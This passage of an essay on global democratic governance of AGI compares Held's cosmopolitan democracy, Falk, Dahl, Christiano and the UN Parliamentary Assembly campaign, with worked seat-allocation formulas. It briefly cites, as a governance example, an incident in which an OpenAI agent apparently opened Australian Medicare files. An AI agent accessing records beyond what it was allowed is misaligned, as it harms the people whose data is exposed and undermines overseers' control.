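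Richard Falk, an American scholar of international law, puts more weight on citizens' movements. In *On Humane Governance* (1995) and related work, he contrasts globalisation from above, led by states and companies, with globalisation from below, led by human rights groups, environmentalists and other movements that organise across borders. In 2001 he and the law professor Andrew Strauss proposed that these groups could help to start a global parliament, or that a limited number of willing states could found one by treaty. The campaign for a parliamentary assembly at the UN has taken a more gradual approach.

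Falk's approach has a practical advantage over Held's reform of the Security Council, because amending the UN Charter requires the consent of all five permanent members, including the United States and China, while a new treaty among other states does not. But an assembly that began without those two countries would have no legal authority over the companies that train the most advanced models. Its influence would depend on whether journalists, voters and foreign governments took notice of it.

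### Three tests, applied to three decisions

Held doesn't want a world assembly to decide everything. One of his principles is that decisions should stay as close as possible to the people they affect, an idea known as subsidiarity. His 1995 book contains three tests for assigning an issue to a level of government:

- Extensiveness: how many people, within and across borders, does the problem significantly affect?
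- Intensity: how seriously does it affect them?
- Comparative efficiency: could a lower level of government deal with it adequately? If so, the higher level should leave it alone.

Held argued in 2003 that matters such as housing, sanitation and policing belong to cities, regions or states, while issues such as the environment, world health and economic regulation need wider institutions.

The decision to start a training run with a 0.1% chance of killing everyone clearly passes the tests of extensiveness and intensity. Comparative efficiency is less straightforward. Kenya can ban such runs within its borders, but that doesn't protect Kenyans from one in Texas. The United States could stop the run in Texas but not one in China, and American politicians cite a competitor's progress as the reason not to stop American runs. So no single state can manage the danger.

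Two states might be able to, however. If the United States and China agreed to ban such runs and inspected each other's data centres, they could remove much of the danger before an assembly could hold its first election. Whether this would count as adequate depends on the objective. The agreement may be enough if the objective is only to prevent the catastrophe, and the third test then gives no reason for a global body. But it fails by definition if the objective includes letting everyone at risk help decide how much risk is acceptable. Held's commitment to autonomy suggests that he would include this, but someone who cares mainly about survival could accept his tests and still prefer the bilateral treaty.

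**Release rules** set how thoroughly a company must test a model before release and which customers may use its dangerous abilities. They affect many people, because criminals could use a model released in California to attack a hospital in any country. The intensity of the effect varies a great deal with the rule. A rule that keeps hacking tools away from criminals protects people from serious harm, whereas one about how a chatbot should label its jokes does not.

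Lower levels of government can do some of this well. A national consumer agency, for example, can fine a company for misleading its customers. But regulators have power only within their own markets, and none can recall a model that people around the world have already downloaded. The tests therefore support global minimum standards for containment and for the most dangerous abilities, with national or regional rules for the rest.

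**Using a model in national schools.** A country's choice of an AI tutor greatly affects its pupils and teachers but hardly affects anyone abroad. Its education ministry can run a trial, listen to parents and cancel the contract, so the decision belongs to the country or a smaller body, such as a school district. The company might keep pupils' data on foreign servers, and states could agree common standards for that, but this would not justify a world assembly choosing a country's teaching materials.

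Schools and lethal training runs are easy cases, but most disputes would be about cases in between. A company would say that its next run was not dangerous and was therefore a matter for national law. The court that Held proposes would have to rely on the company's own evidence to judge the risk before it could apply the tests. Held concedes that people will always contest these boundaries, but he would rather they did so under public rules than leave the outcome to powerful states and markets.

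### How the view differs from its neighbours

Critics often mistake cosmopolitan democracy for a world state, and supporters sometimes count any meeting of governments as a step towards it. Several similar views differ from it on who takes part, what they decide together, and which decisions people must obey.

| View | Who is represented | What is decided | What binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmopolitan democracy | People as world citizens, alongside their states | Issues that states cannot manage adequately on their own | Cosmopolitan law, which courts apply; an assembly's early votes would be advice |
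| World federalism | People as citizens of one world state | Everything its constitution gives to the centre | The world state's laws, which it can enforce |
| Intergovernmental cooperation | States, through their governments | Whatever governments agree to take up | Treaties that a state has accepted |
| Stakeholder representation | Groups that a particular organisation's power affects | That organisation's policies | Whatever the organisation has promised or an outside rule requires |
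| Habermas's limited world parliament | Citizens and states | Peace and human rights | UN law on those two matters; treaties on the rest |

World federalists want a central government that could coerce states, which would control only the matters it left to them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Global Democracy* reports that Immanuel Kant feared a "soulless despotism", and that other critics think one vote among billions would be almost meaningless. Held keeps states in place and gives no single body final authority over everything. But if Congress passed a law that contradicted one from the global assembly, a court would have to choose between them, and a sceptic could say that this court was in effect a world government.

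The UN now works through cooperation between governments. Those who consider this democratic say that elected governments already represent their citizens abroad. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, only about half of the world's states are democracies, so the argument hardly applies to citizens of the rest. For AGI, it also leaves out AI companies, which are not parties to treaties.

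Terry Macdonald's *Global Stakeholder Democracy* (2008) starts from the organisations that hold public power, whether or not they are states, and argues that the people whose lives that power constrains should have representatives who can hold it to account. These representatives need not be elected. An AI company's safety committee, for example, might include delegates from patients' groups, trade unions and writers whose work was used to train its models. Such a committee could be set up within months and would deal with the decisions that matter.

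Archibugi and Held accept this for particular areas but worry that using it widely could undermine political equality. They ask whether the stakeholders in the oil industry are its shareholders, its workers, its customers, or the citizens of countries that produce oil. All have some claim, and nobody has an obvious right to decide how much each should count. A company that picked its own stakeholders could choose ones likely to agree with it. An assembly in which everyone has a vote avoids the problem because people don't have to show a special interest to be included.

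The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas gives a world parliament a shorter list of tasks. He describes three levels. A reformed UN would keep the peace and protect human rights, and in his later work its parliament would represent both citizens and states. Large regional powers, such as the United States, China and a more united Europe, would negotiate on the economy, energy and the environment. States would keep the rest. Habermas thinks that people across the world can agree to condemn wars of aggression and crimes against humanity without sharing much of a political culture, but that redistribution needs closer ties. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, William Scheuerman replies that a global constitution with strong powers of this kind would still amount to a world government.

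Who would govern AGI under Habermas's proposal depends on how he would classify it. A training run that could kill everyone looks like a matter of peace and basic rights, so the parliament would handle it. Rules for releasing AI systems look more like economic regulation, so the regional powers would negotiate them, and Kenyans and Bolivians would depend on whoever negotiated for their region.

### Dahl's doubts about size

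Robert Dahl, who had worried that the all-affected principle would give foreigners votes in American elections, was also the best-known sceptic about democracy above the state. In his 1999 essay on whether international organisations can be democratic, he argued that a larger political unit can deal with larger problems, but each citizen has less influence in it and must delegate more. People in a town can speak at the meeting where a decision is made. In a large country they elect someone to speak for them, and in an international organisation their elected government appoints officials, who bargain with other countries' officials over matters few voters have heard of. *Is There a 'Democratic Deficit' in World Politics?* (2004) reports his view that such organisations cover too large an area for direct democratic deliberation.

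Each member of a 700-seat world assembly would represent nearly 12 million people on average, compared with about 800,000 for a member of the US House of Representatives. Dahl pointed out that citizens barely control foreign policy even in established democracies, where they share a government and a press. He concluded that the international system "will lie below any reasonable threshold of democracy".

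Dahl thought international organisations might be worth some loss of democracy, but he wanted people to admit the loss and stop calling the organisations democratic. This matters for AGI because a company could cite a weak assembly's approval as if humanity had agreed to its plans.

Cosmopolitans can reply that a long chain of delegation and a large population are separate problems. Direct elections shorten the chain, since voters choose their representatives in the assembly with no foreign ministry in between, but each voter's influence remains tiny because the population is so large. Still, Dahl's comparison with a town or a small country is fairest for decisions that a town or a small country could make instead. A Kenyan would lose a good deal of influence over schools if a world assembly took charge of them, but she would lose none by voting on an American training run, because she has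 no influence over it now and no smaller unit in which she votes could stop it.

Archibugi also argues that political systems should be judged by how far they have come and in which direction, rather than divided by a threshold into democracies and non-democracies. Archibugi and Held compare the change they want with the shift from the direct democracy of the city-state to the representative democracy of the nation-state. That comparison is encouraging, although, as Dahl pointed out, representative government gave citizens a smaller part in politics.

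### Christiano's fair association of states

The American philosopher Thomas Christiano accepts that international institutions need democratic legitimacy but thinks they can get it from states. In *Is Democratic Legitimacy Possible for International Institutions?* (2012) and related essays, he defends a fair association of democratic states, in which each government represents its own people, negotiates treaties and is bound by those it accepts. The association is fair only if powerful states do not dictate the terms.

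Christiano has two main reasons for preferring this to a world parliament. The first is that equal votes are fair when people have roughly equal stakes in an institution's decisions as a whole, and people's stakes in international decisions are very uneven, since some countries depend far more on trade or on a shared river than others. The second is that voters need parties, associations and news media to understand complicated issues, and these hardly exist at the global level. The objection that there is no global people is partly about whether the world could develop them.

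Under a rule of pure consent, any government could reject a treaty, even one to prevent a catastrophe. Christiano therefore treats some aims, such as avoiding disastrous climate change, as morally mandatory. A state may still argue about the terms, but it needs a good reason to refuse to cooperate at all. By the same reasoning, the United States would owe other countries a serious justification if it rejected a treaty on dangerous AI training runs. Christiano's model is closer to existing practice than Held's, because governments already know how to write treaties.

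Cosmopolitans have a strong answer about representation. A fair association has no obvious place for the people of undemocratic states, and it gives minorities within democracies only the voice that their government chooses to give them. Fair bargaining is also hard to imagine when two countries have most of the advanced models. A state can stay out of a bad trade agreement by refusing it, but refusing a bad agreement on training runs still leaves it exposed to the effects of those runs.

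Christiano's point about unequal stakes is weakest for a risk of human extinction, which falls on everyone alike. But an assembly that dealt only with such risks would be much narrower than the parliament Held had in mind, and its members would still need voters who could follow what they were doing.

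## The campaign for a parliamentary assembly at the United Nations

An organised campaign supports the deliberative forum that Archibugi and Held describe. A United Nations Parliamentary Assembly (UNPA) would be a new UN body whose members, at first mostly national parliamentarians, would represent citizens rather than governments.

In *The proposal of a UN Parliamentary Assembly*, the Campaign for a UN Parliamentary Assembly complains that the UN Charter, the organisation's founding treaty, opens with the words "We the peoples" but gives ordinary people no part in the UN's decisions. With few exceptions, the people who sit in UN bodies are officials appointed by national governments.

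### From the League of Nations to the 2007 campaign

The idea of a world parliamentary assembly is older than the UN. The governments that designed the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, which began work in 1920, considered plans for a people's assembly but left it out, although the British delegation at the Versailles peace talks supported one. In 1945 Ernest Bevin, the British foreign secretary, called in Parliament for a study of a world assembly elected by ordinary people everywhere. That October a retired US Supreme Court justice helped convene a conference in New Hampshire that declared the new UN Charter too weak to keep the peace and proposed turning the General Assembly into a world legislature.

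These plans made little progress during the Cold War, but interest revived in the 1990s. A Canadian parliamentary committee recommended a UNPA in 1993, and two former UN officials, Erskine Childers and Brian Urquhart, did the same in a 1994 book on UN reform. Dieter Heinrich, a Canadian world federalist, wrote an influential paper on starting with a weak assembly and strengthening it over time.

In April 2007 the Committee for a Democratic UN, now called Democracy Without Borders, launched the international campaign for a UN parliamentary assembly with events in more than ten countries. Former UN Secretary-General Boutros Boutros-Ghali and about 400 parliamentarians from 70 countries endorsed its appeal. The campaigners described the assembly as a "first practical step towards the long-term goal of a world parliament", according to Otto Spijkers's blog post about the launch.

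### How the assembly would grow

In the first stage, each state would choose how to fill its seats. It could send members of its national parliament, in a mix that reflects the strength of the parties and includes both men and women, or it could hold a special election. Over time every state would move to direct elections.

Campaigners have practical reasons for starting with national parliamentarians. Douglas Roche, a former Canadian senator, points out that they have already won an election and usually have staff and money, whereas a worldwide vote would require agreement on electoral cycles and on what makes an election legitimate. However, they would have less time for the assembly because they would keep their jobs at home. Heinrich sees an advantage in those jobs, since members would return to their own parliaments as advocates for the UN and for a stronger assembly. Neither argument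 helps much with countries whose parliaments approve whatever the ruler wants, because their delegates would speak for a government that is already represented at the UN.

The assembly's powers would also grow in stages. The campaign describes the first version as largely consultative. In *Would a world parliament restrict national sovereignty?* it mentions a right to question the Secretary-General and other senior international officials and to hold readings on drafts, as national parliaments do with bills. Andrew Strauss, Falk's co-author, adds that members could hold hearings and publish reports on other UN bodies. Once voters had elected all the members, the assembly and the General Assembly might jointly adopt regulations that bind everyone, under conditions that states would still have to agree on.

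In its first stage, the assembly would have limited power over AGI, because campaigners mainly propose rights over the UN, and the UN doesn't decide which models a company trains. Suppose the assembly had existed when Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had opened Medicare files. If members had the right to question the head of the UN's telecommunications agency, she would have had to answer them, but Sam Altman could have declined an invitation to a hearing.

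Even so, Australian and Kenyan members could have passed a resolution asking AI companies to report such intrusions within days. On the scale of institutional voice, this would be a vote on an advisory decision, which is more than people get from the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. A public vote by elected representatives from most of the world's countries would also be harder for a company to ignore than one of 1,500 written submissions, especially if the press reported it.

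### Three legal routes

Campaigners have proposed several ways to found the assembly, and the easiest would give it the least power over the countries where companies build the most advanced AI models.

| Route | Who has to agree | The most it could confer |
|---|---|---|
| Subsidiary organ under Article 22 of the Charter | A majority in the General Assembly, or two-thirds if members treat the question as important | Rights to debate, question and recommend |
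| Charter amendment under Article 108 or 109 | Two-thirds of UN members, including all five permanent members of the Security Council | Power to make law for every member state |
| Separate treaty | The states that join | Power to make law for the states that join |

The General Assembly could create a parliamentary assembly as a subsidiary organ under Article 22 of the UN Charter, which allows it to set up the bodies it needs for its own work. One or more governments would draft a resolution setting out who sits in the parliamentary assembly and what it may do. The General Assembly would then vote, and no state could veto the result. The resolution would probably need two-thirds of the votes cast, because budget questions require that majority. Once it passed, national parliaments could choose their delegates without waiting for ratification.

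The General Assembly has created other bodies this way. In 2006 it established the UN Human Rights Council by 170 votes to 4, even though the United States voted against it.

The General Assembly can only make recommendations on a matter such as AI, so a parliamentary assembly that it created could do no more. The international lawyer Herbert Briggs argued that states could set up such an assembly without changing international law, but that letting it pass binding legislation would take a Charter amendment or a new treaty. An assembly founded by resolution would also be insecure, because a later majority could abolish it or cut its budget.

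The General Assembly vote would probably also settle whether undemocratic states could take part, since they would be voting on the resolution and are unlikely to support a body that excludes them. Jeffrey Laurenti, then at the United Nations Association of the USA, argued in 2003 that excluding them would be impractical. An assembly without China, most Arab countries and two-thirds of Africa, he said, could hardly expect a formal role in overseeing UN agencies or negotiating treaties.

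Under Article 108 of the UN Charter, two-thirds of the General Assembly's members, or 129 of 193, must vote to adopt an amendment. Two-thirds of the UN's members must then ratify it through their own constitutional procedures, including all five permanent members of the Security Council (the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France).

Under Article 109, two-thirds of the General Assembly and any nine of the Security Council's 15 members can call a general conference to review the Charter, so no single state can prevent one. But the conference's recommendations need the same ratifications as an ordinary amendment, so each permanent member can still block them. States have amended the Charter only five times since 1945, never through a review conference.

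A new UN Charter could create the world parliament that campaigners eventually want, with power to make law for the United States and China as well as for Kenya. A study group of the Global Governance Forum has drafted a "Second UN Charter" with a UN parliamentary assembly as one of its principal bodies. Adopting it within the present UN would require the consent of the United States and China, whose companies build most advanced AI models.

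Falk and Strauss's alternative is for willing states to found the assembly themselves through a separate treaty. Their diplomats would draft the treaty at a conference, each state would ratify it, and the assembly would begin once enough had done so. In *Taking Democracy Global*, his longer case for a global assembly, Strauss thinks that 20 or 30 economically and geographically diverse countries would be enough to start, and that others could join later. He notes that states founded the World Health Organization, the International Labour Organization and the International Criminal Court by treaty.

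The founders could give such an assembly as much power over themselves as they liked and admit only states that hold free elections, but they could not bind anyone else. If Brazil, Germany, Kenya and 20 other countries joined, the assembly might ban the sale in those countries of any model whose maker refused outside testing. Their combined market would give the ban more force than any one country's law has, but it would not stop a company from training a model in Texas.

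Parliamentarians for Global Action, an international network of legislators, has suggested that democratically elected legislators bypass governments and form their own non-governmental organisation. Heinrich doubted that this would be worth the effort, because it would be unclear whom such an assembly represented, and running it would take time that citizens' groups could spend pressing governments on particular issues.

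### Support from parliaments and from governments

By December 2025 more than 1,800 current and former parliamentarians from 138 countries had endorsed the campaign, compared with about 1,200 in the early 2010s and over 1,500 by 2018. The total never falls, because the campaign's *Support* page counts everyone who has signed "over time", including people who have since left office. Even if all 1,800 still held their seats, they would be fewer than one in twenty of the world's more than 40,000 serving national parliamentarians.

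Several parliaments have passed resolutions supporting a UN parliamentary assembly. The European Parliament did so in 2005, 2011 and 2018, and the Pan-African Parliament did so unanimously in 2007. The Latin American Parliament, the Parliament of Mercosur (the South American trade bloc), the East African Legislative Assembly and the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe have also backed the idea, as have both houses of Argentina's congress and the National Assembly of the Seychelles. Most of these are regional bodies that can advise governments but not instruct them. The European Parliament's 2018 text was a recommendation to the Council, where the EU's governments meet, and did not oblige them to act on it.

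In April 2021, campaign groups launched the "We The Peoples" platform, which calls for a UNPA, a senior UN envoy for civil society, and a world citizens' initiative, through which a proposal with enough signatures would go on the UN's agenda. More than 200 organisations and networks support the platform, according to Democracy Without Borders' *Campaign for a UN Parliamentary Assembly*.

The public seems fairly sympathetic to a UNPA, but less so the more powerful the assembly would be. A survey in 18 G20 countries found 52% in favour of a UNPA and 11% against. In 2007 a BBC poll asked about 12,000 people about a global parliament that could make binding policies, with votes based on population. About 38% said they were likely to support it and 34% said they were not, with the strongest opposition in the United States and Australia. The two polls covered different countries in different years,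 so the gap between their results is only suggestive. Parliamentarians surveyed in 1993 expected the public to like the idea but were less sure that people would pay for it.

National governments have given the proposal little support. The campaign's *Milestones*, a list of endorsements and events going back to the French Revolution, contains only three signs of government support since the campaign's launch in 2007: a favourable Swiss government report and statements by foreign ministers of Malta and Malaysia. It lists no government that has sponsored a General Assembly resolution to create the assembly. Probably none has, since the campaign would have every reason to publicise it.

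That is a serious weakness, because the Article 22 route begins with a government drafting a resolution, and governments have little incentive to do so. Roche argues that international negotiations have moved power from legislatures to presidents and ministers, and that a UNPA would move some of it back. Parliamentarians who endorse the campaign would therefore gain from its success, while the foreign ministries that would have to propose it would lose. According to a briefing paper by Canadian world federalists, diplomats tend to see the UN as a place where sovereign states bargain, and see little need for other participants. A foreign minister who sponsored the resolution would also be asking colleagues in 192 other countries to accept closer scrutiny in return for a benefit that would go mostly to other people.

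### The Pact for the Future and UN80

Campaigners had a good opportunity in September 2024, when governments met in New York for the Summit of the Future to agree on how to renew the UN. Democracy Without Borders recounts that more than 150 civil society groups called beforehand for new institutions, including a UNPA, that would give people a greater role in the UN's work. Its members also presented the proposal at an event alongside the summit.

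The governments did not adopt it. In Action 55 of the Pact for the Future, the agreement that came out of the summit, they promised to deepen the UN's engagement with national parliaments "in accordance with national legislation". The UN explains in a report on its work with parliaments that this includes building on what it already does with the Inter-Parliamentary Union (IPU), an association of national parliaments that has had observer status at the General Assembly since 2002. The IPU (2024) welcomed Action 55.

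The IPU is both a competitor to the campaign and a potential ally. In 2005 its secretary-general, Anders Johnsson, wrote that it made "little practical or political sense" to set up a separate parliamentary assembly beside the General Assembly. Campaigners say the two bodies would complement each other, and some have suggested turning the IPU itself into the new assembly. But working through the IPU also lets governments involve parliamentarians without giving them a formal part in decisions. In February 2026 it held a two-day hearing in New York on how parliaments and the UN could work better together, which the United Nations (2026) linked to its UN80 reforms. Participants could speak but had no vote on what the UN did next.

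UN80, Secretary-General António Guterres's programme for reforming the organisation as its funding shrinks, has made the campaign's task harder. In *UN reform advances with deep cuts amid calls for a broader debate*, the NYU Center on International Cooperation quotes Thibault Camelli: "Austerity now defines how reform is pursued". One press estimate put the cost of a UNPA at $140 million to $280 million a year, which the UN will not easily find while it is cutting staff.

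Andreas Bummel, the director of Democracy Without Borders, replies that real reform needs investment, and that a parliamentary assembly would strengthen the UN's legitimacy and oversight. Ronny Patz, an analyst of UN finances, also thinks that new democratic institutions would make the UN more worth paying for. Democracy Without Borders reports both arguments. Both may be right in the long run, but a finance ministry would have to pay now for support that might come years later.

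In 2026 civil society groups working on the UN's goal for peaceful and accountable institutions issued a declaration calling for consideration of a UN parliamentary body. In *Civil society declaration on SDG16 backs a UN parliamentary body*, the campaign presents the follow-up to the Pact and UN80 as opportunities to advance the idea. Bevin had already asked for a study of the idea in 1945.

### Whether a law-making assembly would replace the UN

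The European Parliament's endorsement in 2018 prompted a detailed legal critique, *The parliament of the world* (Deplano, 2020), in the Leiden Journal of International Law. It examines a UNPA that would be a new primary organ of the UN, directly represent the world's peoples and pass binding legislation. Deplano argues that the changes needed to create it would be so radical as "to effectively repudiate" the UN system in favour of a new one.

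The Charter gives this argument considerable support. The General Assembly gives every state one vote, whatever its population, and the founding conference in 1945 rejected a Philippine proposal to let it make law. The Charter does not require member states to hold elections, but a parliament could hardly represent the world's peoples without them. A legislature would also need some way to settle conflicts between its laws and the Security Council's decisions, and no court has an established power to do that. Changing the voting rule, the conditions of membership and the powers of the main organs would replace most of the 1945 agreement.

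Campaigners answer that the first stage requires none of this. A consultative assembly under Article 22 would be one more advisory body within the existing Charter, and governments could create it at their next session if they wanted to. The Global Democracy Coalition's *Policy review* calls such a start "pragmatic and achievable under current conditions". *World Parliamentary Assembly*, a chapter by scholars who want a thorough reform of the General Assembly, similarly proposes an advisory assembly until that reform happens.

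The reply is correct about the law, but it answers a different point. Deplano is criticising an assembly that makes law, and the campaigners largely agree with her about that. The *Policy review* expects the change to a directly elected world parliament to come with "an overhaul of the UN". The two sides disagree mainly about whether replacing the present system would be bad. States have replaced a world organisation before, when they wound up the League of Nations and founded the UN, but it took a world war for them to do so.

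Campaigners still need a reason to expect the first stage to lead to the last. Heinrich argues that the assembly's members, as experienced politicians with access to ministers and the press, would push for an amendment to give themselves more power. Parliaments have often gained power in this way, and campaigners cite the European Parliament, whose members were appointed by national parliaments until direct elections began in 1979. But few of the more than 40 international parliamentary assemblies founded since 1949 have gained any power to make law. The amendment would also still need ratification by the United States and China, however hard the assembly's members lobbied.

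## How seats and votes would be shared out

Non-Americans would hold most of the seats in almost any world assembly, since about 96% of people live outside the United States. But giving Iceland as many seats as India would serve very different non-Americans from giving every person equal weight. Campaigners for a UN Parliamentary Assembly leave the allocation of seats to international negotiations.

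### One formula for three rules

Most rules that depend on population fit a single formula. If *p*ᵢ is the population of country *i*, its share of the seats is

*s*ᵢ = *p*ᵢᵃ / Σⱼ *p*ⱼᵃ

The denominator adds up the same term for every member country, and the founders choose the exponent *a*. If *a* is 0, every term equals 1 and all states get the same share, as in the UN General Assembly. If *a* is 1, a country's share of the seats equals its share of the population, so people count equally. If *a* is ½, shares are proportional to the square root of population, so a country with 100 times as many people as another gets ten times as many seats.

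The table applies the formula to an assembly of seven countries. The last column shares out seats based only on GDP, the value of what a country produces in a year. The rounded GDP figures for 2025, in trillions of dollars, are 30 for the United States, 19 for China, 4 each for India and Japan, 2.2 for Canada, 0.2 for Nigeria and 0.03 for Iceland.

| Country | Population (millions) | States equal (*a* = 0) | Square root (*a* = ½) | People equal (*a* = 1) | By GDP |
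|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 1,460 | 14.3% | 29.9% | 40.4% | 6.7% |
| China | 1,410 | 14.3% | 29.4% | 39.0% | 32.0% |
| United States | 345 | 14.3% | 14.5% | 9.5% | 50.5% |
| Nigeria | 235 | 14.3% | 12.0% | 6.5% | 0.3% |
| Japan | 123 | 14.3% | 8.7% | 3.4% | 6.7% |
| Canada | 40 | 14.3% | 5.0% | 1.1% | 3.7% |
| Iceland | 0.4 | 14.3% | 0.5% | 0.01% | 0.05% |

India and China gain seats each time *a* rises, and their combined share goes from 29% to 59% and then 79%. Nigeria, Japan, Canada and Iceland lose seats each time. The American share is nearly the same under the first two rules, although it reaches about 16% when *a* is near a quarter. The three population rules give non-Americans between 85% and 91% of the seats and differ mainly in which non-Americans get them.

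The result for the United States depends on which other countries are included. Its population is far larger than the average for the 193 UN members, so its share of the seats rises with *a*, from 0.5% under equality of states to about 2.3% under the square root and 4.2% under equality of people. Canada's population is close to the average, so it would get about 0.5% under either equality of states or equality of people, and about 0.8% under the square root.

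### Penrose's reason for the square root

The British scientist Lionel Penrose worked out a justification for the square root that doesn't rest on a compromise between two principles. He did this while studying voting at the UN just after the Second World War. *Square root voting system, optimal threshold and π* (Życzkowski and Słomczyński, 2011) sets out his argument. Suppose the citizens of each country vote yes or no on a proposal, and the country's delegate then casts one undivided vote for the majority's view. A citizen's vote makes a difference only if it decides the national result and the delegate's vote then decides the result in the assembly.

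A citizen decides the national result only when everyone else splits evenly. If each voter is equally likely to vote either way, this happens half the time with three voters, and with *N* voters the chance is approximately √(2/(π*N*)). If all 400,000 Icelanders voted, each would have about a 1 in 790 chance of deciding the result. Canada has 100 times as many people, but a Canadian's chance would be only ten times smaller, about 1 in 7,900.

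For a Canadian and an Icelander to have equal influence overall, Canada's delegate needs ten times the voting power of Iceland's. Equal votes for the two countries would give the Icelander ten times the Canadian's influence, and votes in proportion to population would do the reverse.

Życzkowski and Słomczyński use a European example to show how a measure most people oppose can pass when countries have votes in proportion to population and delegates cannot split them. Suppose 30 million Italians favour a measure, while 29 million Italians and all 43 million Spaniards oppose it. Italy casts all its votes, representing 59 million people, in favour. With tiny Malta's support it defeats Spain, although about 72 million people oppose the measure and only about 30 million favour it.

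Penrose's rule concerns power, the chance that a delegation's vote decides the result, which can differ a good deal from its share of the votes. Suppose the seven countries in the table vote as blocs, with votes in proportion to population and a simple majority needed to win. For each country, the other six can split for and against in 64 ways. China, with 39% of the votes, would decide the result in 28 of them, while the United States, with under 10%, would decide it in 20. Nigeria and Japan would each decide it in 12, even though Nigeria has nearly twice as many votes, and Iceland would never decide it.

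Under the square-root rule, a suitable majority threshold can make each country's voting power closely match its share of the votes. Życzkowski and Słomczyński estimate the best threshold for *M* countries at roughly ½ + 1/√(π*M*) of the votes, or about 54% for the UN's 193 members.

Penrose's argument assumes that citizens vote independently, but people who share a government and a press often don't. If everyone in a country always agreed, its delegate would represent the whole population, and votes in proportion to population would be fair. Życzkowski and Słomczyński accept this but keep the square root rule, because the strength of agreement varies by issue and nobody can predict it when setting a permanent voting rule. On AGI, Americans might well agree more than usual if they expected a training run to bring them jobs and military advantages.

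The argument also depends on each country casting an undivided vote, but the UNPA Campaign wants delegates to vote individually, according to its *How many seats would go to country X, Y, Z?* Falk and Strauss, quoted in *A World Parliamentary Assembly*, expected elected members to form coalitions around interests and political outlook. If three Canadian members can vote two to one, the Canadian minority is already represented, and Penrose's reason for giving large countries fewer seats per person no longer applies. It would still apply to any delegation whose government told it how to vote.

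### Seats for small countries

Campaigners therefore need a different reason to depart from equality between people, and they point to the effect on small states. If 700 seats were shared out in proportion to population, India would have 124, the United States 29, Canada 3 and Iceland none. The UNPA Campaign calculates that the 128 least populous states would together hold around 8% of the seats, and it rejects proportional allocation because it would marginalise most of the world's countries.

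It recommends degressive proportionality, under which a larger country gets more seats in total but fewer per person. Any value of *a* between 0 and 1 has this effect, because seats per person are proportional to *p*ᵃ⁻¹, which falls as population rises. At *a* = ½, an Icelander would have about 60 times as much representation as an Indian.

The European Union's founding treaty requires degressive proportionality in the European Parliament. In *Composition of the European Parliament* (2024), the mathematician Friedrich Pukelsheim calls this the most politically sensitive and procedurally challenging criterion, since the treaty gives no formula. Mathematicians who met in Cambridge in 2011 proposed giving each country five seats and sharing out the rest by population, within the Parliament's minimum of six seats and maximum of 96 per country.

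A similar rule for the whole world could give each UN member two seats in a 700-seat assembly, 386 in total, and share out the other 314 by population. India would have about 58 members, China 56, the United States 15, Canada 3 or 4, and Iceland 2. The 128 smallest states would hold about 40% of the seats with 8% of the people. India would have one member for every 25 million people and Iceland one for every 200,000, so the campaign's description of small states as getting "slightly higher representation" seems to understate the difference.

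The UNPA Campaign's *A democratic world parliament is possible, study concludes* (2009) summarises a study by Andreas Bummel of Democracy Without Borders that compares four ways of allocating seats worldwide. The assemblies would have between 675 and 809 seats, with at least two for every state so that both the majority and the minority in its parliament can send someone. Two allocations rely mainly on population, and the other two also count a state's share of the UN budget. Across the degressive models that the campaign cites, China would have between 3% and 10% of the seats and India between 2.8% and 9%.

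Small states have a reasonable case for a guaranteed seat, because a country with no member cannot raise its own problems. The case for giving them 40% of the votes is much weaker, especially on a danger that everyone faces equally, where sharing power in proportion to stakes means setting *a* = 1.

### Weighting votes by wealth

Some reformers want richer states to have more votes. The American geographer Joseph Schwartzberg proposed averaging three shares: a country's share of world population, its share of UN budget contributions, and an equal share for every member. In *The General Assembly*, Augusto Lopez-Claros, Arthur Dahl and Maja Groff (2020) update the formula for a reformed General Assembly. They replace budget contributions with GDP, using the average of GDP at market exchange rates and GDP adjusted for lower prices in poorer countries. That raises India's weight compared with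 the table above.

Schwartzberg's original formula gives the United States about 9% of the votes, China 8% and India 6%, so each American counts for about six times as much as each Indian. Rufo Guerreschi's planned assembly on AI would also weight votes by population and GDP at first, according to *Case for a much more Inclusive and Democratic Treaty-Making for AI*.

The argument for weighting votes by GDP is that powerful states will not join, pay for or obey a body in which they can easily lose. The World Bank and the International Monetary Fund already give more votes to members that contribute more. But although wealth makes it easier for a country to refuse, it doesn't measure how much the country's people have at stake. A Nigerian has as much to lose from a fatal AI training run as an American, yet GDP weighting would give Nigeria 0.3% of the votes in the seven-country assembly.

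Suppose the assembly votes on a call to pause a dangerous training run, and the United States and China oppose it while the other five countries support it. The motion gets 71% if each state has an equal vote, 56% under the square-root rule, 51% if votes are proportional to population, and about 18% if they are proportional to GDP. Weighting votes by GDP would therefore make the United States and China more likely to take part, but it would give up much of the outside control over AGI that the assembly is meant to provide.

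### Countries without free elections

All these calculations treat a seat for China as giving Chinese people a voice, but whether it does depends on who chooses the person who holds it.

Nord, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Democracy Report 2026*, estimate that 74% of the world's people, about 6 billion, lived in autocracies at the end of 2025. They count 92 autocracies and 87 democracies. Their data come from the Varieties of Democracy project (V-Dem) at the University of Gothenburg, which rates countries using thousands of expert assessments. Many of the autocracies hold elections, but without a fair contest or enough freedom for the press and the opposition.

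The share of people living in autocracies depends heavily on how India is classified. Nord and colleagues class it as an electoral autocracy, a judgement that its government and many of its voters would reject. If India counted as a democracy, the share would fall to about 56%. Our World in Data, which uses the same classification, reports that the number of people with democratic rights fell from 3.9 billion in 2016 to 2.2 billion in 2025, and India's 1.4 billion account for most of the drop.

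Bummel's study found that between 56.9% and 67.1% of delegates would come from countries that Freedom House, an American organisation, classified as electoral democracies in 2009. The campaign still tells readers that most delegates would come from democratic states. Its parent organisation, Democracy Without Borders, has since reported V-Dem's 74% figure. On V-Dem's categories, democracies would hold only about 40% of the 700 seats in the assembly described above. Counting India as a democracy would add 58 seats and bring the share close to half.

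Allocating seats by population makes the problem worse. Of the seven countries in the assembly, Nord and colleagues class only India and China as autocracies. The five democracies would hold 71% of the seats if every country had the same number, 41% under the square-root rule and 21% if seats were allocated by population. The table compares three ways of dealing with this in a world assembly with seats in proportion to population.

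| Response | People with a delegate | Seats held by members from democracies | American share of seats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admit every state's delegates | Everyone | 26% | 4% |
| Admit only freely elected delegates | 26% | All | 16% |
| Admit everyone, require free elections later | Everyone, until the deadline | 26% at first | 4% at first |

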